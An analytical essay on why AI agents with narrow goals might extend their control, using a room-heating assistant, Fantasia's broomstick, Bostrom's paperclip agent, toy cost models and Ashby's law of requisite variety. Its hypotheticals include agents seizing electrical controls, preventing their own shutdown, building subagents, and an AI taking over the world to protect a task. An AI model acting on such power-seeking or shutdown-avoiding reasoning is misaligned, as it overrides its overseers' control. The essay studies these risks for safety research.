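# Optimization strength and goal scope: what makes an AI with a narrow goal extend its control

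## What goal scope, optimization strength and control expansion mean

AI safety researchers disagree about how much control an AI agent will seek to carry out a small task. In this literature, an agent is an AI system that has a goal and a model of the world, and picks the actions it predicts will serve the goal. Some argue that even a trivial task gives a capable agent reason to take over whatever might interfere with the task. Others argue that most of the world is irrelevant to a small task, so the agent will leave it alone.

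Suppose a building manager tells an AI assistant to keep a single room at 20 degrees. The assistant can read the room's thermometer, switch the radiator on and off, send email, place orders and log in to the building's control software. A plain thermostat also has a "goal", as Crawford (2023) remarked, in the thin sense that it acts toward a target state, but it has no means of changing the building's power supply. The assistant does, and a backup generator would make 20 degrees slightly more likely because a power cut stops the radiator's pump. What would have to be true of the assistant, its instruction or the building for the assistant to try to secure the power supply, even though the manager never mentioned electricity?

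### Goal scope

Goal scope is how much of the world a goal covers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) focuses mostly on broadly scoped goals, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines a narrow kind of goal, a task, as one that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort.

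Calling a goal narrow can mean that it involves few variables or that it is limited in place, time and quantity. The instruction "keep this room at 20 degrees" mentions only one variable, the air temperature, but it has no end date. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* includes a clearer example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. This goal involves one variable in a tiny place but has no limit on duration.

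Side constraints such as "use only the radiator", "spend no money" or "leave the other systems alone" reduce what the agent may do, but they add variables to the goal. An instruction not to touch the power supply, for example, has to include the power supply. Counting variables and counting permitted actions can therefore rank the same two goals in opposite orders, so the claim that narrow goals are safe is ambiguous unless its author specifies which kind of narrowness is meant.

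The limit on effort in Arbital's definition fits better under optimization strength, because it restricts how much work the agent does and not how much of the world its goal covers. An agent may also acquire a wider goal in training than its trainers intended. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training may favor goals that are simple to represent, and "follow instructions" may be simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

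### Optimization strength

Optimization strength is how far an agent pushes toward the best-scoring option instead of stopping at an ordinary or adequate one. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose user asks it to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a strong one keeps working on the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

Most of the theory expresses such scores as expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. An action can usually lead to several outcomes, so its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an expected utility maximizer as an agent that always follows a strategy whose expected utility is at least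 as high as that of any other available strategy. If the assistant's utility is 1 when the room stays at 20 degrees all day and 0 when it does not, a plan's expected utility is its probability of success. A maximizer therefore ranks a plan with probability 0.9999 above one with probability 0.999. Tarsney calls maximization a substantive assumption and is skeptical of the argument that training will eliminate every agent that violates it.

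There are several ways to measure optimization strength. The simplest is the probability of success an agent requires before it stops improving its plan, such as 95 or 99.99 percent. A maximizer keeps improving its plan until it can't raise that probability any further.

Another approach compares the agent's choice with ordinary ones. Let q be the share of ordinary options that would score at least as well as the option the agent picked. Then:

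strength in bits = log₂(1/q)

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) introduced this measure and applied it first to outcomes, by counting how many possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one achieved. It also works for plans, by measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. An option in the top half scores 1 bit, and each additional bit halves the share, so an option in the top 1 percent scores 6.6 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) gives 19.9 bits for an option that is one in a million.

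The last measure is the amount of search, meaning how many plans the agent considers, how much computation it uses, or how many steps it takes. The amount of search is only loosely related to the number of bits. An agent that draws N ordinary plans at random and keeps the best will on average land in the top 1/(N+1) of such plans, so it needs 99 draws to reach the top 1 percent and roughly twice as many for each further bit. Guided search can take much less computation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) models machine learning by assuming that bits grow roughly in proportion to training steps.

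The measures can give very different results for the same system. Suppose an unheated room would be within half a degree of 20°C only 1 percent of the time. A thermostat that keeps it in that range achieves 6.6 bits without considering any plans. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes processes that select among explicit candidates from processes that steer by feedback, as a heat-seeking missile does. The same demanded probability can also require different numbers of bits. In a sound building, half of all ordinary plans might keep the room warm with 95 percent probability, so demanding 95 percent takes 1 bit. With a failing boiler, only one plan in ten thousand might do so, and the same demand takes 13.3 bits.

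The number of bits also depends heavily on what counts as ordinary. A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The bits differ enormously between them, and the reader argued that choosing the baseline is essentially the entire problem. In the room example, turning on the radiator scores many bits against a baseline of random command strings, but almost none against what a human caretaker would do. The caretaker baseline is the useful one here because q then measures how far a plan departs from normal conduct. In a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of such a baseline, the designer chooses q.

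Armstrong also objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He saw nothing to fear in an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. That may be fair about what an AI can achieve, but it is less reassuring about control. The generator plan is also only slightly better as measured by the thermometer, yet it extends the AI's control to the power supply.

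Optimization strength can be formally defined as a single adjustable number. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives each state of the world an initial probability and defines an optimizer by how these probabilities change as its power, k, increases. At k = 0, the probabilities keep their initial values. As k rises, the expected score never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on states that score at or near the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's initial probability by e raised to the power of k times its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar parameter, λ, for optimization pressure. Lowering λ keeps the agent close to a base distribution.

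The same formula applies to plans. In an example with invented numbers, running the radiator as usual scores 0.95 and has an initial probability of 99.9 percent, while installing a generator scores 0.99 and has an initial probability of 0.1 percent.

| Optimizing power k | Probability of the generator plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 75% |
| 300 | 99% |

The goal and the building are the same in every row.

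### Control expansion

Control expansion occurs when an agent brings under its influence parts of the world that its goal does not mention. It differs from capability, which is what the agent could do. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) formalizes something close to capability. It defines the power of a position as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best value an agent could obtain from there. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a position that leaves one outcome open has an average best value of 1/2, and a position that leaves two open has 2/3. An agent can have power in this sense without using it. If the manager gives the assistant the password to the electrical controls on the first day, the assistant gains power without expanding its control. Obtaining the password for itself would count as control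 expansion, even if the assistant never used it.

Heating the room also raises the electricity bill and warms the corridor, but these are side effects, because the assistant is not steering either of them. One way to tell whether the assistant controls something is to change it and see whether the assistant changes it back. If someone cools the corridor, the assistant does nothing. But if the assistant has locked a door against draughts and locks it again after someone opens it, the door is under its control.

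An agent could even have few side effects and a great deal of control. Arbital warns that an AI that minimizes its impact as hard as it can might search through strange, extreme options to remove the last trace of that impact. Such an assistant could, for example, manage the neighbors' radiators to keep the corridor exactly as warm as it would have been if the assistant had done nothing.

### Four combinations and the rival explanations

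Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) treats intelligence and final goals as two axes along which agents can vary more or less freely. Goal scope and optimization strength can also be treated as two axes. Strength is different from intelligence, because a very intelligent agent might still stop optimizing early.

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow goal | Keep one room at 20 degrees today. Run the radiator and report any power cut to the manager. | Keep one room at 20 degrees today. Add a generator and spare sensors, and take over the electrical controls. |
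| Wide goal | Improve heating in every home in a city for decades. Adopt a plan that a competent housing officer might have written. | Make as many paperclips as possible, anywhere and at any time. Use all the matter and energy within reach. |

The assistant that reports a power cut worries almost nobody, and the paperclip maximizer looks dangerous on most accounts. The explanations give different predictions for the other two cells. If strength drives control expansion, the room assistant with the generator should reach further beyond its goal than the city's heating planner, and if scope drives it, the reverse should hold. The planner will control thousands of boilers, but these don't count as expansion because its goal mentions them. Extending its control to something like the city's elections would count. Arbital's enchanted broomstick, which is told to fill one cauldron and floods the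 workshop, belongs in the same cell as the room assistant with the generator.

The usual explanation for choosing a generator, rather than something specific to thermometers, is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals make the same means useful. Bostrom argues that some instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation, since an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if the agent still exists. Electricity is also useful for many different goals.

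A modest part of the thesis is provable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the conditions: hold the environment, the objective and the history fixed, and let the old options keep their value at no extra cost. Enlarging the set of available policies from Π₁ to Π₂ then cannot lower the best attainable expected value V:

sup V over Π₂ ≥ sup V over Π₁

In other words, access to the electrical controls cannot hurt if getting it takes no time or money and carries no risk. Real access takes time and money and may provoke the manager into switching the assistant off, so the inequality no longer applies. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the wider use of instrumental convergence in arguments about AI risk, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that power-seeking is among the convergent goals. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that it is, but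 shows that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He expects the thesis to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The room assistant is a long way from that, so we cannot predict what it will do from instrumental convergence alone.

One explanation for the generator is that the AI optimizes too hard. Arbital attributes the galaxies full of pink cars to this, and Cross and colleagues also recommend designs that limit optimization pressure. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. It values three of the settings exactly as people do but gives the top score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. With enough optimizing power, it will choose the crash. However, this result depends on an error in the agent's goal, and the room goal may contain no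 error.

Ngo and colleagues put more weight on scope. An agent that fetches coffee has reason to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, while a broadly scoped goal produces subgoals with much larger scales and longer horizons. If they are right, adding "until six this evening" to the manager's instruction could do a lot to protect the power supply.

An AI's environment may matter more than its optimization strength or goal scope. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points toward a small set of target configurations despite perturbations. What such a system has to control depends on which perturbations can push it off target. In a building where the power never fails, even a strong optimizer gains almost nothing from a generator, but a fairly weak one might order a generator if the power fails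 every week. The law of requisite variety in cybernetics is a general form of this idea. It holds, roughly, that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

The remaining candidate is retargetability, which means that changing an agent's goal setting reliably changes the outcomes it brings about. If electricity helps with most of the goals a manager could enter, and the assistant's behavior follows the setting, then most settings may produce an assistant that secures its electricity, even if it isn't a maximizer. Ngo and colleagues cite work by Turner and Tadepalli that extends the earlier results on power-seeking from optimal policies to a class of sub-optimal ones. If that reasoning applies to agents like the room assistant, making it optimize less hard may not be enough to keep it away from the power supply.

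## Why a maximizer with a small goal may never stop

In two Arbital entries, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument for blaming optimization strength. He argues that an expected utility maximizer would keep using more resources even for a goal as small as a full cauldron. The railway agent of Cross and colleagues caused a crash because its goal contained an error, but Yudkowsky's argument applies even when the goal has no error, as long as the agent keeps pushing toward the best score.

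### Three small goals

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick floods the workshop. Yudkowsky gives the broomstick a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 pm and 0 if it isn't. A broomstick that maximizes expected utility keeps pouring after the cauldron looks full, because it can't be sure that the cauldron is full. Its cameras may be faulty, or its memory of the last bucket may be false. Each extra bucket makes success slightly more likely, so pouring it has a higher expected utility than stopping. This happens even though the goal looks like a task in Arbital's sense, since it involves one vessel and has a deadline, and a few buckets seem enough for the top score. The deadline doesn't restrict what the broomstick does before 1 pm.

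The AI in Arbital's pink-car example has a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink, so extra pink cars add no utility. But if turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that is the maximizer's best plan.

Bostrom made the same point in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can spend extra resources on checking that all 32 meet the specifications, and then on repeated rounds of tests. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) raises the number to a million. The philosopher John Danaher, who discussed the passage that year for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports that Bostrom also imagines the AI building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, meaning that an AI turns a disproportionate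 share of the available resources into equipment that serves its goal. The agent can also make spares if its goal is at least a million paperclips, but it can only recount and repair them if its goal is exactly a million.

The flooded workshop is a side effect, because the broomstick isn't trying to control the water on the floor. But when Mickey tries to destroy the broomstick, it repairs itself and builds subagents that keep pouring. It is then controlling who can interfere with the cauldron, which is not part of its goal. The paperclip agent expands its control as soon as it takes over materials and energy for its testing equipment.

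All three cases rest on the same premises:

1. The agent's utility is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.
2. The agent is never fully certain that the task has succeeded.
3. Some further action always raises the probability of success a little.
4. Further action costs the agent nothing.
5. A maximizer takes every improvement, however small.

If all five are true, the agent keeps going until it has nothing left to use. None of the five is about how much of the world the goal covers, so making the goal smaller would not stop the agent.

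### Why a capped utility does not cap effort

Capping utility at 1 may not make a maximizer stop, because the cap applies to outcomes, while the agent chooses between plans by their expected utility. A plan's expected utility reaches 1 only if success is certain, so the agent can still gain by making success more likely. In the lecture slides *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a maximizer that prefers a 99.99 percent chance of a full cauldron to a 99.9 percent chance, even though the gain in expected utility is only 0.0009.

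Suppose the broomstick is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full. In 999 cases out of 1,000, its utility will be 1 whether or not it pours another bucket, so those cases don't affect its choice. The decision depends on the remaining case, in which the cauldron is not full and another bucket might raise the utility from 0 to 1. A person would weigh that chance against a wet floor and a wasted afternoon, but the broomstick's utility function includes neither, so it pours another bucket.

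In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced the problem to the same source. He pointed out that the broomstick's score is bounded and simple. It doesn't get a point for every bucket, so it lacks that obvious reason to overfill the cauldron. The goal becomes open-ended because the broomstick maximizes the expected value of its score.

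According to Arbital, an agent would use up all the energy in the universe if, whatever prospects it had already secured, it could always achieve a slightly better set by spending one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). This condition is demanding because the improvements must never run out. If they went on forever, there would also be no best plan for a maximizer to pick. Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty by letting the series of plans end at the maximum effort the broomstick can exert. A maximizer that "never stops" therefore does stop at its physical limits, which are much looser for a superintelligence than for a broomstick.

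### Goals with other things in them

The argument's first premise is that the agent values only its task. Yudkowsky's slides contrast the broomstick's utility function with a human one, which also assigns −10 to a flooded workshop, +0.2 to a funny result and −1,000 to somebody's death. Moving to 99.99 percent gains the broomstick only 0.0009. If its utility function included those other terms, it would reject any plan for getting there that raised the chance of a flood by more than 0.009 percentage points, or the chance of a death by more than about nine in ten million.

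That would protect the workshop floor, but Yudkowsky's list ends with "a whole lot more", and a maximizer will still sacrifice anything its designers forgot to include. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that when a system optimizes many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values.

An agent with several goals would also have a reason to stop recounting paperclips, since it could spend the time on something else it values. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, one reader argued that a sensibly designed mind would not merge all its aims into a single function. Another replied that a mind written from scratch could work well with a single utility function. Both may be right, since the premise only has to describe a possible design. This means the argument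 doesn't apply to every agent given a small task, because an assistant can receive a one-line instruction and still have many other things built into its behavior.

An AI with a small overall goal may still have components whose goals are not small. Arbital and Soares both mention a subprocess that manages the AI's memory. If that subprocess tries to make memory use as efficient as possible, its goal is open-ended regardless of the agent's top-level utility function.

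### Doubts that more action can remove

Yudkowsky supports the premise about uncertainty with Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability theory against giving any factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. An agent that starts out certain can't learn from evidence that it was wrong, because updating a probability of 1 always returns 1. Real computers round numbers, and the usual 64-bit format can't distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ from 1. But a program that stores the probability of failure instead of success can represent numbers around 10⁻³⁰⁰, so it would be unwise to rely on rounding to stop a maximizer.

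Permanent uncertainty doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to act, because the action also has to reduce the uncertainty. If the broomstick's cameras, memory and reasoning are all unreliable, its belief that it has poured another bucket is just as doubtful as its belief about the first one. Uncertainty doesn't always make information valuable either. Tarsney discusses Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximizer, since the agent can always act as it would have without it. But the information can still be worthless, as Bostrom notes, if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions. Retesting the paperclips is therefore useful only if a bad result would lead to a repair.

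Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the 32 paperclips is faulty, and each round of testing finds and fixes nine out of ten remaining faults. One round reduces the chance to 1 in 10,000, and another reduces it to 1 in 100,000. The chance keeps falling at this rate only if each round can catch what the previous rounds missed. If every round uses the same badly calibrated gauge, testing soon stops helping, and the agent needs to look for a new gauge or a different method, which is work less directly related to the paperclips.

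Extra resources are not always useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that extra options, even free ones, may not raise the best attainable expected value, and that a trained agent may not use them well. More computing power may be one such resource. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that an agent can improve its predictions only so much by modifying itself. For example, if the remaining doubt is about whether a sensor was broken last Tuesday, and no record of that day survives, Bostrom's huge computer may do little to resolve it.

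*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an agent could never list everything that might become an obstacle to its making paperclips. The possible sequences of steps multiply too quickly for it to evaluate them all, and it would still have to correct for disturbances it hadn't foreseen. The paper gives this as a reason not to build strict maximizers. The argument also partly supports Yudkowsky, because if the list of obstacles is endless, there is always another one to remove, and a maximizer can start on it without a complete list. The difficulty of evaluating so many plans is more of a problem for him, because finding the next useful step takes computation and time.

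### When another step makes things worse

Another bucket could also crack the cauldron. In the heated room from section 1, installing a generator means working on the wiring, and the manager might switch the assistant off after seeing the invoice. These risks make success less likely, so they matter even to an agent that values only success. If the chance that the task has failed is 1 in 1,000,000 and a further step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining it, a maximizer will leave things as they are because stopping has the highest expected utility.

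A defender of the argument can answer that only one of the available steps has to be safe enough. The assistant could skip the generator and buy a second thermometer, which is unlikely to upset anyone. A more capable agent will also find more of these steps and carry them out with fewer accidents. I think this answer holds for many steps, but not indefinitely. As the agent's remaining doubt shrinks, each further step has to be safer than the last to be worth taking, and eventually almost any physical action is riskier than the failure it is meant to prevent.

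Dangerous steps also differ in how useful they are. In the comments on *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, one reader imagined an AI whose task requires decades of progress in materials science and nanotechnology. A nuclear war could ruin the task, so if the AI can find a way of taking over the world that is more certain to work than leaving humanity alone, takeover becomes the best plan. Another reader objected that disabling the nuclear weapons would be easier and more effective. Disabling every nuclear arsenal would still greatly expand the AI's control, but less than taking over the world would. The choice depends on the resources each plan requires and how much risk it removes. If acting required no resources and carried no risk, a maximizer could disable the weapons and then take over as well, as long as the takeover removed some remaining danger.

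### What further action costs

Bostrom writes that the 32-paperclip agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". The electricity bill for a million rounds of testing is a cost to whoever pays it, but not to an agent whose utility depends only on paperclips. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* remarked that nobody would pay the bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. The bill gives the owner a reason to switch the machine off, and a maximizer that foresees this has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

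Scarcity alone doesn't make the agent stop early. If the broomstick has 100 buckets of water and no other use for them, it will pour the most useful ones first, but it will still pour all 100 as long as each one helps. It will leave some water unused only if its utility function penalizes using water or if pouring creates a risk.

Bostrom expects resources to become much easier to acquire as technology improves. Once a superintelligence can build self-replicating space probes, it can collect the resources of a large part of the universe by launching a single successful probe. He argues that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to gather resources elsewhere, because it could use them to build stronger defenses around the planet and computers that find better ways to run it. Gathering more would take so little effort that the process might continue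 indefinitely, even if the returns were declining steeply.

Caring less about the distant future would not necessarily change this. An agent that discounts later resources also discounts the later effort of acquiring them, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worth the effort for agents that lack the technology to do it easily, or for agents whose competitors have already taken the available resources. The room assistant, which has to buy its generator from a shop, is much more like these agents than like the one with the space probes.

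An ideal maximizer takes every improvement by definition, but a real agent can take only the improvements it finds, and looking for them uses time and resources. Soares calls the broomstick's procedure "sorta-argmax" because it may not have time to evaluate every action and settles for one with a relatively high score. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the decision to stop as one of several ways in which an agent divides limited resources, alongside choosing tools and asking a human supervisor for help. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) models an agent whose expected utility always rises as it uses more resources on a decision, but by less and less. If using those resources means giving up something else, further thought eventually isn't worth it. Soares nevertheless expects a broomstick with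 spare resources to keep looking for ways to use them. He is describing agents that still try to get the highest score they can, and an agent that accepts any plan with a 95 percent chance of success may behave differently.

### A toy model of cost and scope

A toy model shows how much difference cost makes, and how it compares with the size of the goal. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose success is worth 1 and an agent can spend r units of resources to make failure less likely. Each unit costs c, measured as a fraction of the value of success. The agent maximizes:

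1 − (probability of failure) − c × r

It stops when the next unit would reduce the probability of failure by less than the unit costs.

Under fast returns, the probability of failure is e^(−r), so each unit of r removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The agent stops at r = ln(1/c). Under slow returns, the probability of failure is 1/(1 + r), and the agent stops at r = c^(−1/2) − 1. If the goal covers k separate variables, each worth 1 and each needing its own protection, the total r is k times as large.

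| Goal and cost per unit | Units used, fast returns | Units used, slow returns |
|---|---|---|
| One variable, c = 0.01 | 4.6 | 9 |
| One variable, c = 0.000001 | 13.8 | 999 |
| Ten variables, c = 0.01 | 46 | 90 |
| Ten variables, c = 0.000001 | 138 | 9,990 |

The agent is a maximizer in every row, but a lower cost c makes it push further in the sense of section 1, because it stops only at a higher probability of success. Under fast returns, it stops at 99 percent when c is 0.01 and at 99.9999 percent when c is 0.000001. When c is 0, the agent never stops, and Yudkowsky's conclusion holds again.

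A positive cost eventually stops the agent, but how soon depends on the returns. Under fast returns, an agent with ten variables at the higher cost uses 46 units of resources, while an agent with one variable at the lower cost uses 13.8. Under slow returns, the ten-variable agent uses far less than the single-variable agent, 90 units against 999. For the single-variable agent to use as much as the ten-variable agent, its cost would have to fall to 10⁻²⁰ under fast returns, but only to about 0.00012 under slow returns. So whether the size of the goal or the strength of the optimization affects resource use more depends on how quickly returns diminish.

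Fast returns are plausible when the agent understands what could go wrong and each check is independent of the others, as in the example where each round of testing caught nine faults in ten. Slow returns can arise when the agent doesn't know how effective its precautions are. Suppose the probability of failure after r units of precaution is e^(−λr), where λ is the unknown effectiveness of each unit. If the agent's uncertainty about λ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the average probability of failure is 1/(1 + r). The agent keeps adding precautions because each may be nearly useless, in which case it needs many of them.

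Risk can also make an agent stop acquiring resources. If each unit has a one in a million chance of ruining the task, an agent under fast returns will stop after about 13.8 units, even if the resources are free and it cares only about success.

Multiplying by k is a simplification. One generator can protect ten rooms, so a wider goal may need much less than ten times the resources. The result also changes if the agent receives a single payoff of 1 only when all ten variables succeed. With slow returns and a cost of 0.01, the agent would then do best to spend nothing, because making all ten likely to succeed would cost more than the payoff is worth.

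An agent can use fewer resources than another and still expand its control more. Suppose the first five units used on a room go to things the goal already covers, such as adjusting the radiator and rereading the thermometer, and any further units go to the building's power supply. Under fast returns, an agent heating ten rooms at a cost of 0.01 uses 4.6 units per room and never touches the power supply. An agent heating one room at a cost of 0.000001 uses 13.8 units, less than a third of the first agent's total, but 8.8 of them go to the power supply.

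## What it takes to hold one variable steady

The single-room agent in the toy model spent its extra resources on the power supply because an agent that has to keep a variable steady must cope with anything that can change that variable. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of how goal-directed systems regulate themselves), published a theorem about the least an agent needs to do this, called the law of requisite variety.

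### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

*Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001) defines variety as a measure of the number of possible states or actions. Ashby's law relates the varieties of disturbances, responses, and outcomes. In a table of these, each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The disturbance comes first, and the regulator then chooses a response knowing which disturbance occurred.

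For the heated room, a small table with invented temperatures might look like this:

| Weather | Radiator off | Radiator low | Radiator high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20° | 22° | 24° |
| Cool | 18° | 20° | 22° |
| Cold | 16° | 18° | 20° |
| Freezing | 14° | 16° | 18° |

The assistant can reach 20 degrees in mild, cool and cold weather, but on a freezing day the best it can do is 18. No choice of settings gives the same temperature in all four rows, because each temperature appears at most once in each of the three columns.

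The law depends on that last condition: for any fixed response, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes. Each outcome then appears at most once per column, so R responses can bring at most R disturbances to the same outcome. With D disturbances, at least D/R different outcomes remain. Here 4/3 rounds up to 2. On a logarithmic scale, in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

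If two kinds of weather have the same effect on the room at every radiator setting, the condition fails and the bound is too high. One remedy is to count them as a single disturbance. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) does this by counting only environmental states that require distinct responses.

### Sixty-four disturbances and one thermometer

Suppose the room faces 64 equally likely disturbances, and each would leave it at a different temperature, a tenth of a degree from the next. That is 6 bits of variety. If the assistant has 8 radiator settings, or 3 bits, at least 8 temperatures remain possible, which is 3 bits. With settings 0.8 degrees apart, the assistant can achieve this minimum and keep the room within a band of eight neighboring temperatures. Whether that is good enough depends on the manager's tolerance.

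| Temperatures the manager accepts | Fewest responses needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 |
| 1 | 64 | 6 |

The goal concerns one variable in every row. An assistant can leave the radiator alone if its manager accepts any of the 64 temperatures, but it needs a separate response to every disturbance if it must hit a single temperature.

Tolerance can also mean an acceptable chance of failure. Suppose weather is the only disturbance on 95 percent of days, somebody leaves a window open on 4 percent, a valve jams on 0.9 percent and the power fails on 0.1 percent. An assistant that has to succeed on 95 percent of days only needs to deal with the weather. At 99 percent it also has to deal with open windows, and at 99.9 percent with jammed valves. In this building, an assistant has a reason to consider the power supply only if its requirement is stricter than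 99.9 percent, which means it has to optimize quite hard.

If the power fails one day in seven instead, even an assistant that accepts a 10 percent failure rate has to deal with the outages. The difference comes from the room's exposure to disturbances, which neither the goal nor the assistant's optimization strength determines. A windowless room deep inside a building might face only 8 of the 64 disturbances, and 8 responses could then hold it at exactly one temperature.

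### Missing knowledge and buffers

The basic law assumes that the regulator knows which disturbance has occurred and which response fits it, and that nothing else softens the blow. An extended version drops these assumptions. Heylighen (2014), in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, uses it to analyze how organisms survive:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(A|D) − H(A) − B

H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. When all possibilities are equally likely, it equals the logarithm used above, and it is lower when some are more likely than others. E is the variable that has to stay steady, so a successful regulator keeps H(E) small.

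H(D) is the variety of disturbances. In Heylighen's example, a person in an armchair faces fewer dangers than one trekking through the Amazon rain forest.

H(A) is the variety of responses available. An explorer with a gun, medicines and water filters has a higher H(A), and so can deal with more of what the forest contains.

H(A|D) is the regulator's remaining uncertainty about which response to use once a disturbance has occurred. It has a plus sign because missing knowledge makes regulation worse. For example, a bag full of antidotes is little help to someone who doesn't know which snake bit them.

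B is buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. For example, clothing too thick for a snake's fangs protects the wearer from bites by any species and requires no knowledge of snakes.

In the example with 64 disturbances and 8 settings, an assistant that always chooses the right setting has H(A|D) = 0, which leaves 3 bits of variation in the temperature. If it chooses settings at random, H(A|D) rises to 3 and cancels H(A), so all 6 bits remain, as if it had no radiator. If it always chooses the right setting and the walls absorb 2 bits, only 1 bit remains, which corresponds to two temperatures.

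Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, point out that H(A) − H(A|D) is the mutual information between the responses and the disturbances, meaning how much one reveals about the other. A large set of responses therefore helps only as far as the agent's choices track the disturbances. According to a theorem in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce the uncertainty of the outcome by at most one bit more than the best control without sensing. An agent can thus have reason to collect information far outside its goal, such as weather forecasts or notices from the electricity company. Reading a forecast gives it no control over the weather, but installing sensors in other people's flats would extend its control.

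### Why a thermostat manages with two settings

A thermostat looks like a counterexample to the law because it can only turn the heating on or off, yet it copes with weather, visitors, ovens and open doors. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a similar example, a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, moving randomly at a higher or lower rate. The page uses it to argue against a popular stronger version of the law, which requires a controller to have at least as much variety as its disturbances. That version leaves out buffering and, according to the page, doesn't hold in general.

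The thermostat can handle many causes of cooling with only two settings, on and off. Most of the things that cool a room require the same response, so they count as one disturbance. The thermostat can also switch repeatedly, so six on-or-off choices in a row make 64 different sequences. It works by feedback, correcting a deviation after it appears, so it doesn't have to identify the cause.

Heylighen notes that feedback may correct a disturbance too late to prevent irreversible damage. This drawback matters more as the tolerance narrows. The alternative is to predict the disturbance and act before it affects the variable. If a manager accepts a half-degree dip, the assistant has time to react, but if the manager accepts no dip at all, it has a reason to watch the street door, the boiler and the weather.

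A power cut defeats the thermostat in another way. With the power off, every radiator setting has the same effect, so the variety of settings that helped against cold weather no longer helps. To keep the room warm, the assistant has to do something other than adjust the radiator.

### Four ways to keep the room warm

The inequality contains several terms that an agent can change, and the choice between them determines how far its control extends.

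| Method | What it changes | Example in the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to each disturbance | Raises H(A) or lowers H(A\|D) | Turn up the radiator when the room cools; start a generator when the power fails |
| Buffer against all of them | Raises B | Store heat in a large water tank |
| Insulate the variable | Keeps part of H(D) from reaching the room | Seal the window frames |
| Remove disturbances at their source | Lowers H(D) itself | Take over the building's electrical controls; stop the tenants from opening windows |

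Buffering and insulation overlap, and Heylighen counts protective clothing and fur as buffers. Still, it is useful to distinguish softening a disturbance that gets through from closing the route by which it arrives. Neither is always enough. Heylighen notes that fur alone can't keep a body warmer than its average surroundings, and a well-sealed room with no heating will also cool down in winter.

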